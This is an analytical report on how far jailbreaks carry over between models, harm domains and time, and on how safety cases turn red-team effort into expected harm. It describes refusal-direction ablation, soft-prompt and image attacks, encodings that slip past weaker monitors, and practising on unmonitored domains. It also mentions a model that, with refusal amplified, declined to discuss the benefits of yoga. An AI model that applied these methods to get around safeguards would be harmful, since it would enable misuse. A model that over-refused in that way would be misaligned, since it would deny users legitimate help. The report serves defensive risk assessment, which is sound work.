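Here "reliably" means at least nine times in ten. Most of the loss comes from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data as well adds little. Reusing the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, barely helped. Small differences in how the hardware does the calculations seem to be enough for a rerun to produce a different model.

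These results still show substantial transfer. The correlation of 0.78 between models trained on different data is high. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run with the same data. This fits Angell and colleagues' conclusion that strong jailbreaks tend to transfer.

The most effective jailbreak often differs between models from different pretraining runs. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of such pairs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. An attacker who moves to a new model can expect the jailbreak that worked best on the old one to keep much of its effect, but should expect another to work better. Red-teaming results for one model are therefore weaker evidence about a successor pretrained from scratch than about an update of the same model.

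The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and all had the same architecture. The study also counted failures to refuse, whether or not the response gave useful harmful help. The automatic judge missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the estimated average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed the same gap between shared and separate runs.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the internals

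In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offer a different explanation of why only some attacks transfer. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change the numbers inside it. Models trained on similar data learn to respond similarly to inputs, but they may store the information very differently. So an attack on the input can transfer between models, but an attack on the internals usually can't.

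A toy example shows why. Suppose model 1 turns an input into two numbers, (a, b), and outputs the first. Model 2 stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (b, a), and outputs the second. Both output a, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. Changing the input so that a rises by 5 raises both outputs by 5. But adding 5 directly to the first stored number raises model 1's output by 5 and leaves model 2's unchanged.

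Their general version replaces the swap with any invertible linear transformation. Let the first model compute

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the internal representation and w the weights that read it out. The second model's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), and its readout weights are Qᵀw. The Q's cancel, so the two models agree on every input, including one that an attacker has altered. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. These are equal only if the two representations happen to line up in the right way.

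Jailbreaks rarely transfer between models by chance. If two models' internal representations differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first model affects the second, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as strongly. For H = 4,096 that is roughly 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't differ by a neat rotation, so they also experimented on ten image classifiers trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical. Changes to the raw images that were made to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often or slightly less. Changes to a classifier's internal layers mostly fooled only that classifier, though changes at the first layer, where the models had diverged least, transferred to some extent.

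The language model experiments used "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of text. These jailbroke the models they were built on, though results varied a lot from run to run. They almost always failed on other models, but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model, produced by further training on three datasets. These versions were nearly identical internally, with an average similarity above 0.9 on a scale where independently built models scored below 0.05.

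This last result brings the explanation close to that of Angell and colleagues. Under both explanations, an attack transfers if the two models process it similarly enough. Text attacks have an advantage because every language model starts from roughly the same kind of input.

Text attacks can still fail to transfer between closely related models if a developer defends against them. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked well on a base model had a success rate of zero on an adapted version of it. The adaptation appears to have been the paper's own defense against suffixes, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary updates affect transfer.

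### Why image jailbreaks transfer poorly

Many chatbots accept images, which can also be used to jailbreak them. According to Gupta and colleagues, two groups found in 2024 that image jailbreaks hardly transferred between models. Researchers had expected them to transfer at least as well as text jailbreaks, because an image gives an attacker far more room for small changes than a sentence does. Rylan Schaeffer, who is also an author of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, led one of the groups. His group saw little or no transfer even when it built the image against eight models at once.

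This is consistent with the theory, even though an image is an input, because of how these models are built. Many consist of a vision system that turns the image into numbers, an adapter that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Each developer trains its own adapter, so the language model receives the image as internal numbers specific to that product, much like a soft prompt.

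Gupta and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first built text suffixes against pairs of models that accept images and tried them on 14 others. Success rates for a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher on models that shared an underlying language model with the pair it was built against. The text suffixes therefore transferred between models where image jailbreaks did not. The researchers then built attacks on the image data just after the adapter, and these also transferred. Both results suggest that image jailbreaks lose their effect at the adapter.

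The second 2024 group, led by Javier Rando, also saw no transfer between Chameleon models, which handle images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images in very different ways, but they didn't test any of them.

Newer attacks haven't done much better against commercial models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding images built on a small open model raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes this to the difference in size between the models. The same result would also follow from Gupta's explanation, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

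### Systems with separate classifiers

Almost all of this research tests models without separate classifiers. On a system that has them, a transferred jailbreak has to work on the new model and get past the classifiers. If it works on the model 40% of the time and passes the classifiers 10% of the time, and the two are independent, it succeeds 4% of the time. An attacker can practice getting past a model's refusals on an open model, but has no copy of the company's classifier to practice on.

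Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers partly because they think the weakness lies in how models represent inputs and that more safety training won't fix it. They didn't test any classifiers. If two companies trained their classifiers on similar examples, the argument that jailbreaks transfer between similar models might apply to the classifiers too.

Tests on commercial systems in 2026 show low transfer. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts built on an open Qwen model worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less often than on several open models. In *ContextualJailbreak*, average success on two Claude models was at most 16.2%. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which studies how to choose among known jailbreaks, reports a 21% success rate in a preliminary test on proprietary models.

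Classifiers probably don't explain all of this. *JailBound* lists filtering as one possible cause, along with model size and differences in safety training. Commercial classifiers also concentrate on a few harm domains, so many requests in a general test may never trigger one. Running the same transferred prompts on one model with its classifiers on and then off would show how much they contribute, but usually only the developer can do that.

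The FAR.AI tests are more informative about whole systems because they used the same combinations of techniques on four of them. No combination that was universal on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so in these tests success on a weak system did not predict success on a strong one.

The same method can work on more than one such system even if the prompts it produces don't transfer. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), one automated method got harmful biology answers past both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, after separate searches of 660,000 and 800,000 queries. The paper's transfer claims are about new questions on the same system, so they don't show that a prompt built for one company's classifier would pass the other's.

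### The July 2026 claim

In July 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have one technique that works on all leading models. No independent confirmation seems to have been published.

How surprising it would be depends on whether "one technique" means a fixed prompt or a general strategy. A fixed prompt that worked on every leading system would go against most of the results above, especially FAR.AI's from the same month. It is much easier to believe that a skilled person could adapt a general strategy to each model, because the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's failure to break the two strongest systems doesn't refute the claim, because its tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

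To confirm it, someone other than Pliny would have to follow a written description of the technique and test it on every model with the same list of requests and the classifiers running. They would also have to report how much they changed the technique between models. One forbidden answer from each model wouldn't be enough, because a jailbreak can transfer to every model and still work on only one request.

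## Do jailbreaks carry over between harm domains?

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with ransomware may or may not also get it to help with a nerve agent. This depends heavily on which safeguards the jailbreak defeats, because refusal training covers every subject while many classifiers cover only one.

The content of a jailbreak can also tie it to one subject. Claiming to be testing your own company's network is a plausible excuse for asking about malware, but not about anthrax. An encoding or a role-play is usually easier to reuse on another subject.

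### A single direction for refusal

The best-known reason to expect jailbreaks to cross domains is a finding about how models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. A model represents a prompt as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found the average point for harmful instructions and the average point for harmless ones, and the line between the two gave them a direction, r.

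They then removed the part of the model's internal state that lay along r. If x is the original list of numbers and r has length 1, the new list is

x′ = x − (x · r)r.

The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. With r removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

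The harmful instructions used to find r came from four general collections. If each subject had its own refusal mechanism, removing one direction should have left many refusals in place. An attacker who suppresses r in these models probably weakens refusal for most harmful subjects at once.

Users of a commercial chatbot can't edit its internal state, but a prompt may have a similar effect. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that meaningless suffixes, like the ones Zou and colleagues built, suppress the same direction.

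Removing r didn't always work so well. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, it succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen 7B. On Llama-2 7B, the rate was 23% with the default system prompt and 80% without it. The wording of the Llama prompt didn't fully explain the difference.

### More than one direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. The single-direction account is therefore too simple, but this result doesn't show that different harmful subjects depend on different directions.

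*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It compared 11 types of refusal in three open models. Some types concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crime, while others concerned questions too vague to answer or tasks the model couldn't do. Each type had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

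When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for core safety refusals, refusals of hate speech, help with crime and other inappropriate requests fell sharply as well. The geometry alone might suggest that most of these other refusals would survive, because removing one of two directions with a similarity of 0.5 leaves the other with 87% of its length (√(1 − 0.5²)). After the removal, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or otherwise unsuitable for reasons unrelated to safety. Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests of every type, and the choice of direction mostly affected how they phrased the refusal.

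So the models seem to have several mechanisms for declining requests, but the harmful subjects largely share one. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports more mixed results. It breaks the models' internal states into smaller features, and several harm categories share some of these features. Disabling the features linked to refusal reduced refusals more in some of its seven categories than in others. Neither study directly compares biological weapons with cyberattacks.

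Developers may also be able to separate the mechanisms. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model with a special marker for each category of refusal. This gave them separable directions for controlling refusals by category. A shared mechanism may therefore result partly from how developers currently train models.

A jailbreak can suppress refusal without removing the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A classifier that reads the model's internal state, like the probe in Anthropic's production system, might therefore still detect the harm.

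### Practicing on other subjects

If refusal works in much the same way across subjects, an attacker should be able to find jailbreaks that work on one subject and use them on another. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* tested this on 15 open-weight models. The study's attacker is a novice who has a list of 70 known jailbreaks but doesn't know which ones work on a given model. Software tries them on practice requests and learns to favor the ones that succeed. It then chooses jailbreaks for 1,239 new requests in finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm.

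To test transfer between domains, the researchers took each of the six in turn and let the software practice only on the other five. They tried six ways of choosing jailbreaks. For each one, average success across the domains and models stayed within about six percentage points of the usual result. (The paper gives the difference as "6%", but it is a gap between two success rates.)

This table shows success rates for two of the methods when the software had no practice in the domain it attacked. Thompson sampling learns one overall preference among the jailbreaks, while LinearCB also accounts for the content of each request.

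| Domain attacked | Thompson sampling | LinearCB |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 83.4% | 31.3% |
| Education | 85.1% | 36.0% |
| Finance | 87.6% | 60.8% |
| Healthcare | 81.8% | 45.2% |
| Legal | 83.0% | 54.8% |
| Public harm | 84.8% | 51.7% |
| Average | 84.6% | 47.2% |

The Thompson sampling results are what we would expect if the same jailbreaks work best in every domain. LinearCB did much worse in some domains than in others, but its low average can't be mainly due to a lack of practice in the right domain, because that average was also within about six points of its usual one.

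Even without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to about 44% of the test requests. Thompson sampling's 84.6% success rate therefore closed about 73% of the gap between that baseline and 100% ((84.6 − 44) / (100 − 44)).

The model could matter much more than the harm domain. A jailbreak that did very well on other models worked only 6% of the time on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Running Thompson sampling on gpt-oss-20b itself turned up less obvious choices and raised the success rate to 49%.

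The researchers ran the open-weight models themselves, so the attacks were tested against the models' refusal training but not against any company's domain classifiers. The result fits the idea of a shared refusal mechanism, but it can't be extended to a system with a separate biology classifier, because an attacker would learn little about getting past that classifier from practicing on finance questions. Biological weapons also weren't one of the six domains. The paper's only test on a commercial system was a small one on Grok.

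Practice on other subjects could still help an attacker against a protected system. The attacker could find a way around refusal training using requests that no classifier covers, then work on the biology classifier separately. A developer that monitors only the most dangerous domains might miss this practice.

### Classifiers for particular domains

Suppose a technique gets past refusal training on every subject, and four domains each have their own classifier. If the technique has an independent 30% chance of defeating each classifier, it has a 76% chance of working in at least one domain (1 − 0.7⁴) but only a 0.8% chance of working in all four (0.3⁴). Domain classifiers should therefore make broad jailbreaks much rarer than jailbreaks that work in at least one domain.

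FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every domain except biology, where filters stopped most plain requests before they reached the model.

The assumption of independence fails if the classifiers share a weakness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. If a company built all its domain classifiers on the same small model, one such encoding might get past all of them.

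### What AISI found in different categories

The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI has defined universal jailbreaks in two ways. The full report describes them as attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests for a given model". AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a blog post from the same month, says they override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". An attack that gets a model to answer every question about pathogens, but fails in every other domain, would fit the report's wording but not the post's. The finding that every system had a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't establish that every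 system had one that worked across domains.

AISI's best-known figure, a roughly 40-fold rise in the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, covers only biological misuse. It comes from testing two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known vulnerability on the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a newly developed jailbreak on the later one. This comparison of two systems doesn't show a trend across the industry, and AISI reports much more limited progress outside biological misuse.

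The difference between domains on one model can be nearly as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, a roughly 30-fold difference.

The gap in search times suggests that some jailbreaks don't carry over. If the jailbreaks found in 10 minutes had also worked for biology, the team could have reused them and finished in minutes, so presumably they failed there. A jailbreak that takes five hours to find for biology might work on less protected subjects, since it has already beaten stronger safeguards, but it might also depend on a pretext that makes sense only in biology. AISI's times don't show whether such a jailbreak would carry over, because AISI measured how long it took to find a jailbreak in each category, not how well it then worked in the others.

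AISI says protection is uneven partly because companies have put more effort into some categories and some monitoring models cover only one category. It adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking requests there inconveniences fewer honest users. Even within a category, models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Testing often follows the same divisions. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and its internal guidance on biological misuse, and AISI looked for universal jailbreaks against the company's biosecurity safeguards. A test like this can measure very well how wide a range of biology requests a jailbreak works on, without anyone trying it on a cyber request.

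AISI's later results suggest that cyber safeguards have improved. Its universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours, and those for GPT-5.6 often took hours, compared with about 10 minutes for the non-biological categories in Davies's talk. This comparison is rough because the models and requests were different, and Davies didn't say the 10-minute figure was for cyber. There seems to be no newer comparison of categories on a single model, and AISI listed no second Trends Report among its posts up to late October 2026.

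Biology safeguards can still fail. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Davies's team got instructions for making anthrax from an unnamed chatbot in 2026, after software sent it thousands of prompts.

Most domain-specific protection disappears on open-weight models, because whoever runs them can switch off the monitors. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may still work, because a jailbreak can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

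### What breadth across domains adds

An attacker with one aim gains little from a jailbreak that works in many harm domains. Someone who wants to make a pathogen doesn't benefit if the jailbreak also works for ransomware. Some plans, such as hacking a chemical plant's control system, need help in two domains, but two separate jailbreaks would be enough, and finding two is much easier than finding 20 jailbreaks for 20 questions.

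A jailbreak's breadth across harm domains matters more once it is public, because more people can use it. Suppose 1,000 people who see it intend harm, of whom 900 want to hack something, 95 want explosives and five want a biological weapon. If the jailbreak works only for hacking, 900 people can use it. Extending it to explosives adds 95 users, and extending it to biology adds only five, but those five could do the most damage. Both extensions count equally in a tally of domains and in 0DIN's score for the share of subjects affected.

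The range of domains a jailbreak works in also helps a developer find the fault. If a technique works only on cyber requests, the likely cause is the cyber classifier or a cyber-specific pretext. If it works on malware, explosives and hate speech alike, refusal training has probably failed, along with any classifiers meant to cover those subjects. A single toxic answer posted online is much weaker evidence of a broad failure. Davies notes that people often post such answers soon after the release of a model that looked robust in its system card, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others.

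A failure of refusal training matters even in domains where the jailbreak doesn't yet work. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful biology requests and a classifier independently stops 95% of the rest, so 0.5% get through. If a new technique disables refusal training but doesn't affect the classifier, 5% get through, ten times as many as before. The technique would still fail any reasonable test for a universal biology jailbreak, but the developer would be relying on the classifier alone until it retrained the model.

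## Which kind of generality matters for which threat

A jailbreak that saves one attacker months of work can be useless to another, because attackers differ in how many answers they need, how much they already know, whether an equally capable model with weaker safeguards would meet their needs, and whether they need help once or over months. Much of the disagreement about generality comes from people picturing different attackers.

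People who care most about request breadth usually picture a novice who needs help for months. Those who prioritize capability gain often picture a skilled hacker looking for one flaw that no other tool can find. FAR.AI pictures someone who will use any model that is good enough. Each group may be right about its own attacker, but a developer has to plan for all of them and needs a way to estimate expected harm from a jailbreak's properties.

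### From red teamers' hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues set out one method in their example safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. A control case, like the example from Clymer and colleagues, argues that safeguards stop people from misusing a model that is capable enough.

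The developer wants to show that the expected harm from its AI assistant stays below a threshold, T, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage a year. It considers novices who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to evade. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the project, and red teamers try to get them answered. They can reword or split the requests and take them in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer) and tracks how many requests each person gets answered over time. Whenever it would have banned a red teamer's account, it instead adds the time needed to get around the ban, which a separate team measures, to that person's total.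 The resulting curve, E(r), shows how long a person must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

The next step estimates how much misuse this delay prevents. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days on an unguarded model. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days. If p_pre(t) is the chance that a novice with the unguarded model succeeds after t days, the chance with safeguards, p_post, follows from

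p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress but takes longer, so safeguards prevent harm in this model only because some people give up first. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer works out R with the guarded assistant and again for a world without it. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The published formula for the world without the assistant uses the unguarded model's success curve, apparently a misprint.)

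In an example with invented numbers, ten novices a year attempt a project that needs 40 answers, at two a day. Eight would give up after 30 days and two after 90. Anyone who gets all 40 answers has a 5% chance of success. Without the assistant, the two patient novices have a 1% chance each and the others have none.

With an unguarded assistant, all ten novices finish on day 20, which gives 0.5 expected successes a year. If evading the safeguards takes 30 days, only the two patient novices finish, on day 50, and the figure drops to 0.1. Without the assistant it is 0.02, so the guarded assistant adds 0.08. If a success causes $1 billion in damage on average, the added harm is $80 million a year. A universal jailbreak that anyone could find online would raise that to about $480 million, because the other eight novices would then finish before giving up.

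Finally, the developer compares the result with T and doesn't release the assistant if the risk is too high. After release, the red team keeps working and also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they show how to test whether it is short enough. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, including for people already partway through a project. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough. If the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would be too slow.

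### Where the four dimensions enter the calculation

Request breadth shapes the curve E(r). A universal jailbreak takes time to find, but each answer after that takes almost no effort, so the curve rises once and then flattens. With narrow jailbreaks, it keeps rising. In the example, a novice who spends 30 days finding a universal jailbreak finishes on day 50. A novice who writes 40 narrow jailbreaks at a day each finishes on day 60. The risk is the same in both cases because nobody in the example gives up between those days. In this model, breadth matters only when the time it saves lets someone finish who would otherwise have quit.

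How long a jailbreak keeps working matters because of the one-month response and patching. The hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly detected jailbreaks, and its specialists judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. A new universal jailbreak would therefore give a novice about three useful answers before the patch, while a red teamer could use it on the whole list at once. To make the test realistic, the developer also patches after every three answers a red teamer gets. The effect of daily patching depends heavily on the limit of three, because a novice who can collect 40 answers on the first day and use them over the next month is much less affected by it.

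Model transfer matters only indirectly. Red teamers can use published jailbreaks, so one that transfers from another model lowers E(r). It is harder to settle whether the baseline, the risk in a world without this assistant, should include the harm people do with rival assistants. If it does, two companies with equally capable models and equally weak safeguards could each correctly report that their own model adds almost no risk.

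The calculation doesn't account for how many harm domains a jailbreak works in. It covers one route to harm, and the safety case relies on a separate claim that no other route in the same class could push the risk above T. A jailbreak that works for both pathogens and malware would undermine two safety cases at once, but each would include only the harm from its own domain.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They think a developer can correct for this by choosing cautious values, though too much caution would cause false alarms. Their simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse. That may be roughly right for biological weapons, which few people want, but it seems wrong for cybercrime. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests are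 enough to cause significant harm. The argument therefore fits an attacker who needs many answers much better than an expert who needs only one.

Some of the inputs are also hard to measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for ending once harmful content appears and for rarely measuring what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The safety case addresses both gaps largely with specialists' estimates. Trials that compare people with and without a model would be better evidence, although *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that their results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and what tasks they get.

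### Risk assessments in 2026

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a similar calculation as a common standard for AI companies. It also sets thresholds in terms of expected harm and separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, with risk models for cyber and biology. But it estimates a model's capabilities from indicators such as benchmark scores, while the safety case's main input on safeguards is red teamers' hours.

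Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers many of the same factors for biological and chemical weapons, including how long a novice needs help, how often a working jailbreak is available and how quickly the company can respond. It concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. Its argument is mostly qualitative, so a reader can't enter a different number of answers and see how the conclusion changes.

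Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At one day in ten, a novice would have access on about six days of a 60-day project. Whether the gaps would delay or ruin the project depends on how long the novice can wait for answers.

As of February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025. The company had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones found privately through its bug bounty and by outside testers.

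In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report hadn't considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. This kind of failure can also invalidate the safety case's calculations. Even if red teamers need 100 hours to get past a classifier, someone using a platform where it is switched off doesn't have to do that work.

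Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their shortness is reassuring only if an attacker needs many answers to cause harm.

The August report formally models the risk from misaligned AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, describes its treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formalized. The report also leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, an omission thezvi (2026) calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's most detailed public risk assessment therefore has only limited coverage of two of the three threats compared below.

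Other companies may publish less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 11% for risk modeling because its framework did not describe, step by step, how help from a model would lead to harm.

### Three threats, one jailbreak

A hypothetical jailbreak works on 75% of the requests in one harm domain, on one company's model. Each company patches it ten days after someone first uses it on that company's model. The table shows how changing each of these properties alone affects three threats. All the numbers are invented.

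The table gives the hours spent finding jailbreaks for the biological project, in which a novice needs 20 answers. A jailbreak that covers most of the domain takes 50 hours to find, and a narrow one for a request it doesn't cover takes 25. One column assumes the novice needs help throughout 60 days, and the next assumes they can ask everything in one session.

In the critical vulnerability case, a skilled hacker has chosen one program, and the jailbreak works on it. The model has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and asking the same model again doesn't raise that chance. In the cybercrime case, someone posts the jailbreak, and 100 low-skilled people a day then try it with one request each. The table gives the number who get help.

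| Change to the jailbreak | Biological project, 60 days | Biological project, one session | One critical vulnerability | Low-skilled cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 425 hours | 175 hours | 20% chance | 750 people |
| Works on every request in the domain | 300 hours | 50 hours | 20% chance | 1,000 people |
| Also works in a second domain | 425 hours | 175 hours | 20% chance | 750 people |
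| Also works on a second, equally capable model | 275 hours | 175 hours | 36% chance | 750 people |
| Lasts 60 days instead of ten | 175 hours | 175 hours | 20% chance | 4,500 people |

#### The biological project

Over 60 days, the novice needs six broad jailbreaks, one after another, and five narrow ones (6 × 50 + 5 × 25 = 425). Persistence saves the most time, because one broad jailbreak then lasts the whole project. Transfer saves the second most, because the novice can move to the other company's model when the first company patches the jailbreak, and needs only three broad jailbreaks.

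If one session is enough, the ranking reverses, because request breadth cuts the search from 175 hours to 50 while transfer and persistence save no time. Anthropic leaves open whether one session could be enough for a non-expert.

Even a jailbreak that works on every request saves no time for an expert who needs only two answers, because finding two narrow jailbreaks takes 50 hours in total, the same as finding a broad one.

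All these hours also matter only if no equally capable model is easier to jailbreak. If one is, the weakest-model argument applies, and changes to the original jailbreak make little difference.

#### The critical vulnerability

When a hacker has a single known target, only transfer helps, because a second model gives the hacker another chance to find the flaw. This raises the probability of finding it from 20% to 36% (1 − 0.8²), assuming the second model is as good at finding flaws as the first. If it isn't good enough, none of the four kinds of generality changes the result. The result then depends on how capable the jailbroken model is, which the severity scales are meant to measure as capability gain.

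Request breadth becomes useful if the hacker will settle for a flaw in any of 20 popular programs. Suppose the model has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw in each program. A jailbreak that works for requests about 15 of the programs gives a 54% chance of finding at least one flaw, and one that works for all 20 gives 64%. If the 15-program jailbreak also works on a second, equally capable model, the chance rises from 54% to 79%, so transfer still matters more than breadth. Breadth matters more if the second model can't find flaws this difficult.

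Finding one flaw may also take more than one request. A hacker who needs a long session with the model needs a jailbreak that keeps working throughout it, even to get one result. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to longer, multi-step tasks.

Persistence has a different value for a hacker who can wait. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who saves a jailbreak until a stronger model comes out. It assumes that the value of a working jailbreak rises by the same amount each time model capability doubles, reaching twice its original value after one doubling and three times after two.

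Suppose an unused jailbreak doubles in value every four months, and each month there is a 10% chance that an update happens to break it. Waiting four months then raises its expected value by about 31% (2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.31). If the monthly chance is 30%, waiting cuts the expected value by about half. So a developer may have reason to fix old weaknesses even when nobody seems to be using them.

#### Low-skilled cybercrime

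The number of attackers matters most here, and it grows most when a jailbreak lasts longer, because new people keep finding it. In the table, transfer to a second model adds no attackers because users try both models as soon as the jailbreak appears, and both companies patch it ten days later. A lone attacker can save the second model for later, but a crowd won't coordinate to do that. If the second company took 60 days to patch, transfer would help as many people as persistence does.

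Extending the jailbreak to biology adds nobody to the count, but many of the same criminals would probably want it to work for fraud too, so domain breadth matters more for this threat than the table suggests.

The ranking also depends on how many kinds of help each criminal needs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI's effect on cybercrime is greater across the whole attack chain than in developing exploits. Suppose every attack needs seven different answers, and the jailbreak has an independent 75% chance of working for each. About 13% of users get all seven, or 133 people in ten days. Making the jailbreak last 60 days raises this to about 800, while making it work on every request raises it to 1,000, so breadth now ranks first.

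AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic's report says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." If that is right, a jailbreak can make more people capable of an attack as well as help existing criminals work faster. The safety case's fixed number of attempts would not account for the additional attackers.

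All these counts are based on the assumption that no free model does the same tasks without a jailbreak. If one does, a broader or longer-lasting jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help.

### Measurements that would settle the disagreements

A trial would show how many answers novices need if it gave groups of them different numbers of answers for a safe stand-in project. It could also show how long they need access if half of each group had to ask all their questions on the first day and the rest could spread them over eight weeks.

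If the people who asked all their questions on the first day did nearly as well as the others, patching a jailbreak after ten days would offer little protection.

The trial would have to resemble the threat closely enough to count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) draws three requirements from developers' own safety frameworks. The users must be non-experts, the model's help must enable them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and the model must give expert-level instruction that makes a material difference. No safe trial can test the second requirement directly, so people could still dispute how well the trial's stand-in represents a real weapon.

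Records of actual misuse would help show how much attackers already know. Scripps News reports that the people in Anthropic's five biological case studies were working scientists. Anthropic also found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, though it couldn't tell whether anyone intended harm. The people in these cases seem closer to the expert with a few gaps in knowledge than to the novice with 20 questions.

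But detected cases aren't a representative sample of attackers. A scientist's project may generate more suspicious traffic than a novice's, and a novice may give up after a few refusals. Anthropic could compare how many prohibited answers each expert and each novice received before it closed their account. If most of the experts stopped after two or three useful answers, a safeguard aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks would miss the more realistic danger.

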